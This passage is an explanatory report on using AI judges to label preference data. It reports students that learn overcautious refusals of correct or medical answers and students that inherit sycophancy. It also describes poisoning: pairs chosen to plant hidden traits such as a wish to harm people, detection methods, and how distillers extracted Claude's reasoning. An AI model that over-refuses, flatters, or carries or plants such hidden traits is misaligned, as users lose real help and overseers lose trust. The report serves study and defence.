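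All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so its gap could be at most about 1. The physicians' review is incomplete, so the study can't yet show whether the models' rankings of their own answers were more accurate than the other judges' rankings.

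The evidence suggests that judges favour their own text because its style is familiar, more than because they recognise it as theirs. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested judges from four open model families on answers by other models in those families. These answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges, and adjusting for human verdicts on the same pairs didn't shrink the effect. The judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability, token for token, that they assigned other text, and adjusting for this familiarity removed 61% of the effect. The evidence for self-recognition is mixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, but when Ansari and colleagues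 showed the judges who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

Earlier studies counted some confusion as self-preference. A judge that can't solve a mathematics problem may guess that its own wrong answer is better than a right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge usually chose the replacement about as often. Such guessing accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average, but the remaining bias was large for some models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being better, 23 points more than it gave other models' comparable wrong answers.

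In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But labeling a selection as the judge's own rather than another language model's raised its rating by about 0.4 points out of 7, whether or not the label was true. A judging prompt should therefore never mention where a response came from.

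For DPO, it makes little difference whether a judge prefers its own writing because it recognises the text or because the text is familiar, since the label is the same. This bias matters most when one response in a pair comes from the judge or a closely related model. If both come from the student, the bias can only favour the one that reads more like the judge's writing.

### The preference leakage experiment

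A judge that favours its own style might also favour a student that has learned that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base versions of both students, which had not already learned to follow instructions from another model's answers.

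The three models that had written the training answers then judged the students against each other on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the AlpacaEval results for two copies of Mistral, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

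Each judge preferred its own student. The leakage score takes the win rate that each student got from its own teacher and measures how far it lies above the average from both judges. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% and Gemini's 54.05%, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right)=\frac{0.199+0.169}{2}=18.4\%$$

When the two students are about equally good, this is close to the number of points by which the judges disagree, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3.

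Averaged over the two sets of questions, the score for this pair of teachers was 23.6% with Mistral as the student and 27.9% with Qwen. Pairs that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later, scored between 10.4% and 14.8% when the other teacher was GPT-4o or Gemini. When Llama was paired with GPT-4o or Claude, the score was close to zero. The score detects only tastes on which the two judges differ, so those students may still have picked up tastes that their teachers share. If GPT-4o and Llama both favor numbered lists, for example, both students will write them, both judges will rate them well, and the score will stay at zero.

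The judges favoured their students even though they could not identify them. Each judge did about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked whether a response came from its own student. The students' writing did carry traces of their teachers, since a small classifier (BERT, a 2018 language model) correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming.

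Li and colleagues also compared training methods, using Mistral as the student with GPT-4o and Gemini. For DPO, they first fine-tuned the student on human-written data. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each label pairs of responses, and trained a separate copy of the student on each set of labels.

| What the student got from GPT-4o or Gemini | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
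| Answers to imitate (SFT) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Labels on pairs (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that a student picks up less of a judge's taste from labels than from text, though it comes from one student and one pair of judges. The 2.7% on AlpacaEval could be chance. Li and colleagues connect the result to findings that models memorise less from pairs than from SFT. A simpler explanation is that labels contain none of the judge's writing. A student may learn more from a judge's labels than the 5.2% suggests, because the score doesn't measure what both students learned from labels on which GPT-4o and Gemini agreed.

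### Grading a student with the judge that trained it

Suppose Claude labels the travel agent's pairs and later grades the trained agent, preferring its trips to the original agent's in 68% of comparisons. Part of that gain may come from better trips, and part from a shared taste for things like cheerful confirmation messages. If an unrelated judge prefers the trained agent's trips in 58% of comparisons, the ten-point difference roughly measures the taste that Claude shares with the trained agent but not with the other judge. This happened in experiments by Xia and colleagues, where one method's lead halved when a model other than the labeller did the grading.

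Picking a judge from another company helps, but the judge's training history matters too. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and the judge still favoured that student, with a leakage score of about 20%. Close relatives of the teachers scored 8.9%, while older models from the same companies scored only 2.8%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and a related model can't count as independent verification. Panels of judges need the same care, since changing the mix of model families on the panel changed 18.5% of the verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

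If only a related judge is available, a developer can try to correct the judge's bias. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's response, minus how often it wrongly preferred the other response. This error bias, which is different from the leakage score, started at 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they asked GPT-4 to be impartial and 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on similar held-out examples and subtracts it, lowered it to 7.3. The remaining bias could still change the result of a close comparison between two training methods.

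The student also needs a test that doesn't depend on a model's taste, which a panel of models can't provide. For the travel agent, a script can check the hard requirements, and travellers who don't know which agent booked which trip can compare the rest. *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* gives an example of what such a test can catch. Increasing the number of trainable parameters in a small DPO student raised its agreement with GPT-4's labels from 62.8% to 64.8%, but the share of people who preferred it to the untrained model fell from 66% to 60%. Each of those shares comes from about 150 ratings, so the drop could be chance. Still, someone choosing by agreement with GPT-4 alone would have picked a model that people liked no better, and possibly less.

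### Refusals, opinions and manner

A student can also learn not to answer questions when the judge wrongly rejects its answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to teach small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers, so answering earned 0.08 on average, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know".

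After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had been able to name before, none of which appeared in the training questions. It would no longer name the capital of the Roman Empire, though it still named Kazakhstan's. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" as a response, Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them. The judge had also given "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, but this fell below the 98% threshold, which the researchers had chosen to be strict enough to teach caution.

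The student's habit was cruder than the judge's. Another judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while its student refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% on present-day ones. The student turned a difference of degree into a rule about a whole category. The judge's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to the student. Even training on the preferences of a grader with the answer key corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

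Nobody has shown the same effect in DPO, but pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to a correct answer could plausibly cause it. A stronger judge may help. Students trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge lost none of these capitals, although Sonnet was also judging at a more lenient setting. A majority vote of five smaller judges didn't help, because they shared the doubt. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained student gives consistently, then counting the rejections by topic.

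Political leanings are another possible inheritance. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score test answers for political slant. They gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a balanced one 15.5. A lean of that kind need not be strong to matter. Suppose a judge prefers one side's answer in 60% of pairs and the student starts out giving the two answers equally often. At the minimum of the DPO loss with β = 0.1, the odds of giving the favoured answer become

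$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

so the student gives it 98% of the time.

Experiments also show amplification, though not always as extreme. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that pairs of demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the majority than the data did. This effect was stronger when training ended with SFT or DPO than with reinforcement learning. DPO on a balanced set of pairs left an existing lean mostly in place, while SFT on balanced answers removed it. If a judge's labels have tilted a student, DPO on new balanced pairs may therefore not be enough to correct it.

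Students trained to imitate a teacher's answers can pick up its opinions as well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small students on a politically slanted teacher's answers to mathematics, common-sense and exam questions. The students moved towards the teacher's opinions, even though none of the questions asked for an opinion.

A judge's preferences about manner pass to the student because the student can apply them to any question. In Yue and Vance's experiments, students trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge's preference for harsh answers from scores alone. Drawing responses from many models doesn't protect against this, because Curci and colleagues' argument for a varied pool assumes that the judge chooses on quality alone.

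The evidence on sycophancy, an assistant's habit of agreeing with its user, is less direct. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophancy can be passed on through preference pairs on neutral subjects, but this does not show that a judge passes on its own sycophancy. A developer can test a judge for sycophancy by giving it pairs in which the worse answer agrees with the user.

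### When many students share one judge

The calculation with β = 0.1 also shows how DPO can make a student's answers less varied, since an answer that wins 40% of the comparisons almost disappears. Liu and colleagues found that DPO made models highly confident regardless of how mixed the opinions in the data were, and suggest that this may reduce the diversity of their responses. Different students may at least come to favor different answers if different people label their data, but they will tend to favor the same ones if one model labels all of it.

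Yue and Vance's results come closest to testing this. After training with the same strict judge, Llama and Qwen students, which come from different companies, refused to name 98% and 82% of the capitals of former states they had known. Using a different judge for each student might not have made them behave differently, since at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected 76 to 88% of the correct answers that one judge rejected. This evidence is indirect and comes from two small students and short factual questions. Open-ended writing would be a better test because it allows more good answers that a student could stop giving.

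Developers can limit the loss by leaving out pairs that differ only in taste, or by using soft labels with a larger β. With β = 1 and soft labels of 60% for the favoured answer, the student in the example would give that answer 60% of the time.

### When inheritance is the aim

Developers often want these effects, though the word "leakage" implies that they don't. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as standard practice to train frontier models towards values written down in advance, as in Constitutional AI. Someone who picks Claude as a judge may want a student that shares its honesty or its care with medical questions. Human raters also have tastes, which are seldom written down where anyone can inspect them.

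This is a good argument for passing on values that the developer has chosen and stated, but it doesn't cover everything else a judge passes on. Doubt about the capitals of former states, for example, isn't a value in any constitution. The student can also learn a cruder version of a value the developer wants, as it did with the judge's partial doubts. Claude might weigh each medical question on its merits, while a student trained on its labels learns to refuse medical questions in general. A developer who wants Claude's caution could write it into the judging instructions, then check that the trained student still answers the medical questions that Claude would answer.

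## Can preference labels carry traits that nobody can see in the data?

Preference labels have carried hidden traits in experiments designed to produce this effect, but the effect was clearest when researchers deliberately selected the data. When the only source was a judge's hidden liking, student models shifted slightly and rarely gave different answers. A hidden trait has no apparent connection to the pairs, unlike the previous section's preference for long or cautious answers, which anyone could notice by reading enough pairs. For the travel agent, the worry would be a judge that likes one airline and passes this on through its labels for routes that the airline doesn't fly.

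### Learning a liking from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then used SFT to train a student, a copy of the original model, on the lists. The lists never mentioned owls, but the student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

Their explanation starts from the parameters that the teacher and student share. Suppose the teacher gained its trait through a small change Δ to its parameters. On an unrelated prompt, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters has the same J. If it takes a small gradient step to reduce its squared error on the teacher's outputs, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the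 teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(J^{\top}J\,\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. A student that starts from other parameters has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

This fits the first experiments, in which, according to Anthropic's account, traits did not transfer reliably between different base models. Likings did transfer in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

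Later work found weak transfer between models that share much less. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and compared each with control students trained on lists from a teacher that didn't favor the animal. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded every control's, and the median rise in those runs.

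| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

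By chance alone, the share of runs in the last row that exceed every control would rarely be above about 4%, so some transfer between architectures is real. But it is far weaker than transfer within one model.

The hidden signal can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. The random lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in the OLMo models.

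### One direction inside the model

In many of these experiments, the teacher gets its trait from an instruction, which changes its activations (the values it computes while processing text) but not its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" to get a single direction, called a steering vector. Training a student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with that vector.

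Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of its new liking. One direction therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect in these models.

The account also helps to predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, neither adding the steering vector to the original model nor training on the teacher's numbers ever made the model name the animal. The vectors were less useful between models, and those from OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

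Tang and colleagues dispute part of this. In their small models, they could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer after accounting for the strength of the teacher's preference. They also found transfer with a plain optimiser and with all parameters trainable, while Blank and colleagues had found none under either condition. Both studies train students on a teacher's text or token probabilities, so neither directly tests transfer through preference labels.

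### How one choice per pair could be enough

In principle, labels on the student's own answers can also move an unrelated trait. Let B be any measure of the trait, such as the log-probability that the student names the owl as its favourite animal. At the first step of DPO, every pair has a margin of zero, so a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes B by about

$$\Delta B \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\sum_i \big[k(y_{c,i}) - k(y_{r,i})\big], \qquad k(y) = \nabla_\theta B \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

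Here k(y) measures how much B rises when training makes response y more probable. The label determines the sign of each term. The terms mostly cancel if the labels are unrelated to k, but add up if the labels tend to favor responses with a higher k.

Suppose the two responses in every pair differ in k by one unit, and a judge's hidden preference leads it to choose the one with the higher k in 51% of pairs. Nobody reading the pairs would notice a lean of one percentage point. Over 100 pairs, it adds up to 2 units, far less than the typical random variation of 10, but over 30,000 pairs it adds up to 600 units, against a random variation of about 173.

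The size and sign of k depend on the student's parameters, so a hidden liking transfers only if the judge happens to favour responses that move this particular student toward that liking. This is more likely when the judge and the student are copies of the same model.

### Testing it with DPO

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B as both judge and student. The student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The researchers measured how much the judge's probability for each list increased when the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The list with the largest increase became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response.

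The judge's probabilities determined both which two of the five lists formed the pair and their order. That gives 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt. The paper describes the label as a single bit, which counts only the order.

They used DPO to train one student on up to 30,000 pairs with the original labels and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. They then asked both students for their favourite animal, using many wordings of the question. The table shows how often the student with the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with reversed labels did. The last three rows come from a version closer to ordinary judging, in which the judge saw two lists and picked the one that better reflected its "inner preferences".

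| How the judge labelled the pairs | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the change in each list's probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| By picking a list, with the liking in its instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| By picking a list, with the liking from fine-tuning and instructions | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| By picking a list, with the liking from fine-tuning only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

With the first method, the labels carried the liking for cats and lions but not for pandas. For those two animals, training on the original labels raised a student's liking above that of a control student, and training on the reversed labels lowered it below the control's. The gap between the original-label and reversed-label students was about six to eleven times as large with DPO as with SFT on the same lists. That makes sense, because DPO cancels what the chosen and rejected lists have in common and leaves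 the difference that the judge selected for.

When the judge picked a list directly, the results were inconsistent. The 0% for cats is as extreme as the 96% for lions, but in the wrong direction. A cat-loving judge has no obvious reason to make a student like cats less, so two training runs may differ this much by chance. The percentages don't account for that possibility, since each compares two trained students on many versions of the same question. The same possibility weakens the positive results in the first row.

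Magistrali and colleagues also had the trained students write new lists for a second round of labelling and training. The transfer strengthened with SFT, but with DPO the gap between the two students shrank for all three animals. The abstract's claim that transfer strengthens over repeated rounds therefore matches the SFT results but not the DPO results.

A developer who uses Claude as a judge normally gets a written choice, and the evidence is weakest for that version. The first method instead requires the probability that the judge assigns to every token of a given response.

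### A hidden liking in reinforcement learning

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) has a better control for luck, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to like one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, and training made the student more likely to write the higher-scoring lists in each group of eight.

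The researchers trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but their judges had different likings, such as one for elephants and the other for tigers. Comparing the two students removes the changes that either judge would have caused, which matters because the hidden liking accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect.

The design had 48 combinations of student, animal pair, type of list and source of the judge's liking. Two failed an initial check. The researchers ran 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of the other 46 and established transfer in 18, always in the direction of the judge's liking. In those 18, the odds of naming the first animal rather than the second differed between the two students by a factor of 1.02 to 1.18, typically about 1.07. At 1.07, if one student named the two animals equally often, the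 other would name its judge's animal 51.7% of the time.

Such small shifts rarely changed the students' actual answers. The researchers sampled answers in twelve of the combinations, and the students' choice of animal shifted in two, by less than one percentage point each. Neither shift is significant after correction for the twelve tests.

They also checked the cause in two combinations by giving both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

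The scores seem to carry the judge's liking for an animal through accidental associations. With number lists, telling a judge that it loved a certain animal also changed how much it favoured larger numbers. With invented words, the judge favoured words that shared letters with the animal's name. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left much of the number preference unchanged, so part of the signal comes from the mere presence of the animal's name in the instructions. When the researchers trained students under both wordings in six combinations, the students' liking for the animal rose in five with "love" and still rose in three with "hate".

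Judges from the other model family also had these associations, but favoured different lists. The researchers did not establish transfer in any of the 46 combinations with a judge from the other family. They also tried larger judges with 8 billion parameters in 16 combinations and did not establish transfer, even when judge and student came from the same family. They could still have missed weak transfer.

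### Choosing which ordinary pairs to keep

A dataset can carry a hidden trait even if every label in it is correct. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) only chose which pairs to keep from ordinary preference datasets, using a method they call logit-linear selection. They did not change the responses or the labels.

The method relies on small leans adding up, as they do in the DPO formula above. Almost any pair leans very slightly towards or away from almost any behaviour. In a full dataset, these leans largely cancel. The method estimates each pair's lean using a model instructed to show the target behaviour. It then keeps the pairs that lean most strongly towards that behaviour.

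In one demonstration, DPO on selected pairs that contained no Spanish made a student model answer in Spanish. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the researchers removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. Each remaining pair can look harmless, so reading them one at a time can be misleading.

Unlike the likings passed on through number lists, these effects carried over to students from other model families. This is probably because different models represent the meaning of ordinary text in similar ways, whereas the link between elephants and a slight excess of large numbers is an accident of one model's training. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* found a similar effect with SFT, where normal-looking text passed positive feelings about New York City, Catholicism or Stalin from one model family to another.

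Developers who filter pairs with a judge could in principle cause the same problem by accident if the judge has a hidden bias, but these experiments don't test that. They deliberately select pairs for one behaviour and usually keep only a small part of the dataset. A filter that keeps most pairs and doesn't target a behaviour should have a much weaker effect.

### Harmless likings and harmful traits

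A preference for owls is harmless and easy to measure. It is also easy to shift, since there is no strong reason for a model to prefer one animal to another. A harmful trait has to overcome the student's safety training, so results for animals don't establish how easily harmful traits would transfer.

Harmful traits have transferred through a teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues passed on misalignment by training a student on a misaligned teacher's step-by-step reasoning.

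Traits have also transferred through selected pairs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from a public preference dataset of 740,000 to encourage either sycophancy or a wish to harm people. They used a model with only 1 billion parameters to estimate how strongly each pair favored the trait, then used DPO to train that model and four unrelated ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, on the selected pairs. The trained models showed more of the targeted trait than both the original models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

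This is the strongest evidence that DPO data can carry something dangerous that a reader would miss. But someone had to search a large dataset for the right 3.4%, so it resembles an attack more than an ordinary labelling mistake. The earlier case, in which sycophancy passed through pairs on neutral subjects, is closer to an accident. Hu and colleagues cite it as early evidence that such effects occur outside specially built datasets.

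The evidence is weaker when a harmful trait comes only from a judge's scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* repeated its design with judges that had a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, in twelve combinations with 40 pairs of students each. By the end of training, the students had shifted toward the judge's preference in four combinations and away from it in two. When students were asked to choose a description of their own manner, their choices shifted toward the judge's preference in three combinations, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. The students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about Claude or about large students.

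### Finding a hidden trait in a dataset

Even a strong model can't reliably find a hidden trait by reading the data. In a discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, one of its authors describes telling Claude that a dataset might be poisoned and asking what the poison was. Claude identified it in one of three datasets.

Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE that looks for an instruction that would have the same effect as training on the data. It has three steps:

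1. **Learn an artificial instruction.** The model's parameters stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts a block of numbers in the place where the system prompt would go, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. **Ask the model to put it into words.** The researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and it tries to describe the block of numbers in ordinary language.
3. **Search for a better wording.** The model proposes the description one sentence at a time, and the search keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

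Of 20 instructions recovered from number lists written by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven common prompt-optimisation methods were given 20 attempts each, and none produced an instruction that named the animal.

For preference data, the method searches for an instruction that lowers the DPO loss. Hu and colleagues tested it on their sycophancy and misalignment datasets, running the search three times for each student. A second model read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how the training would change behaviour. For almost every student, at least one of the three instructions usually led to a correct guess. Instructions recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

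A developer can run the search on an open-weight student without access to the judge's internals. The results need careful reading, because the recovered instructions can include invented details. One recovered from the sycophancy data included a digression about carbohydrates. A single instruction may also describe only the most obvious effect of a dataset. All the main tests used data that the researchers had built to carry a trait, so it isn't known how well the method would work on pairs that a judge such as Claude had labelled in the ordinary way.

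Finding a trait in the data also doesn't mean the student will acquire it. The method recovered the animal from lists that hardly affected Llama students. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to those students' system prompts during training and testing brought out the liking for that animal. So a dataset that seems harmless after one training run may have an effect under different settings.

Testing the student's behaviour avoids this uncertainty, but the test has to cover more than the expected trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourites in categories such as colours, animals and cities. In 75% of 900 cases, the student's liking for some other option rose more than its liking for the teacher's favourite. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's liking for green more than for emerald, so testing only for emerald would underestimate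 the change.

### Which defences help?

Removing every mention of a trait from the data is not enough, because most of these experiments already did that.

Using a judge from another model family helps against hidden signals in arbitrary material such as number lists. Anyone who uses Claude to label pairs for an open-weight student already has this protection. It isn't reliable for ordinary text, because both selected preference pairs and normal-looking SFT data have changed students from other families.

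It also helps to keep the judge's instructions free of anything irrelevant to the comparison, such as a persona left over from another project. In one combination in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, just rewording the sentence about what the judge liked removed the shift in the student. But in eight of the 18 established transfers, the judge had acquired its liking through fine-tuning, and editing the instructions can't remove a trait acquired that way.

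The same researchers propose checking a judge before training. They instruct the judge to hold a trait and have it score a sample of the student's answers, then repeat the scoring with the opposite instruction. They then measure whether the difference in scores favours answers that would move the student towards the trait. In the tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this identified the three combinations in which the student never moved. The check covers only traits that someone thought to name, and it requires the judge's log-probability for each complete answer, which a developer can't get from Claude's written verdicts.

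A control run is more practical. Before using a filtered dataset, a developer can train one student on it and another on the same number of pairs chosen at random from the unfiltered data, then compare the two on sycophancy, responses to harmful requests and other behaviour unrelated to the task. Hu and colleagues used this comparison to confirm that their selection had changed the students. It can reveal a shift caused by the filter but not one caused by the labels, because the same judge labelled both datasets. To check the labels, the developer has to train the second student on the same pairs as the first, with labels from an unrelated judge or from people. Both checks need several training runs because two students can differ by chance.

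## May a developer train on Claude's judgements?

Anthropic lets customers train some models on Claude's judgements, but not models that compete with its own, unless it has approved the project. For example, customers may train a sentiment classifier but not a general chatbot. This is a problem for DPO because developers usually use it to train chatbots or similar models. OpenAI and Google have similar rules.

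### Which students are allowed

Clause D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibits customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", except as Anthropic expressly approves, and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives the effective date as June 17, 2025.

The clause does not define "competing", but Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may train tools for sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. They may not train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. So a developer could apparently use Claude's labels to train a summariser with DPO, but not a model like Zephyr or Tülu 3.

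The help page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, this would rule out the permitted sentiment classifier, which has to learn from labels. The prohibition probably applies only to competing models, but a developer should confirm that before relying on it.

The travel agent falls somewhere in between. It does only one job, but like Claude, it writes text and operates websites. Its developer should ask Anthropic for written approval before paying for 100,000 labels.

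The clause has no exception for research, and Anthropic's *K12 Terms* put the same restriction on schools. Published papers such as *FinTrace* train models on Claude's labels, but they don't show that the terms allow this, because Anthropic may have approved a project or may simply not have objected.

### Is a one-letter label an output?

Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". The definition has no minimum length, so a reply of "1" is an output. This classification hardly matters, though, because D.4 restricts what customers use Claude for, whatever form the replies take.

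D.4 makes no exception for training that copies little, so it doesn't matter that a student model may learn less from Claude's labels than from its writing. Training a reward model on the labels first probably doesn't avoid the restriction either. A reward model is a kind of classifier, which looks permitted, but a developer who builds one to train a chatbot is still using Claude to train a chatbot.

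The restriction applies even though customers own their outputs, because a contract can limit what people do with things they own. Anthropic also assigns its rights in the outputs only if the customer complies with the terms. It can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking D.4. If the violation leads a third party to sue Anthropic, the customer has to cover the claim, and the contract's usual cap on liability doesn't apply.

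### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (November 2023) already combined the ban with exceptions. A copy of OpenAI's terms held by the reseller Carahsoft includes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". That could cover a model that sorts bookings by risk, but not one that makes bookings. OpenAI restricts the use of output, not of the service, so whether a one-letter label counts as output matters more here than under Anthropic's terms. It very likely does count, since the label is the judge's reply.

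A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the services to develop models that compete with them. Like Anthropic's, this rule restricts use of the service, so it covers labels of any length. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* records that the 2026 terms still prohibit developing competing models. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service*, last modified on March 14, 2023, was stricter and barred customers from using the services to develop any machine learning models.

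### What Anthropic says other companies took

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of breaking these rules on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. These are its counts for five of them:

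| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Judging or grading reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | no |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | no |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | only in the February account |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | yes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | yes |

The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning between tags by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the transcripts for SFT. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

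Some of the requests asked Claude for judgements. DeepSeek had Claude grade tasks using rubrics, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu had Claude judge model outputs and score and filter training data. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade another American model's answers to hacking challenges. Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers. Anthropic doesn't give the share of exchanges that involved grading, and neither account mentions DPO. Grading was probably a small part of Zhipu's use, since most of the 3 million exchanges Anthropic counted over ten days were for cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

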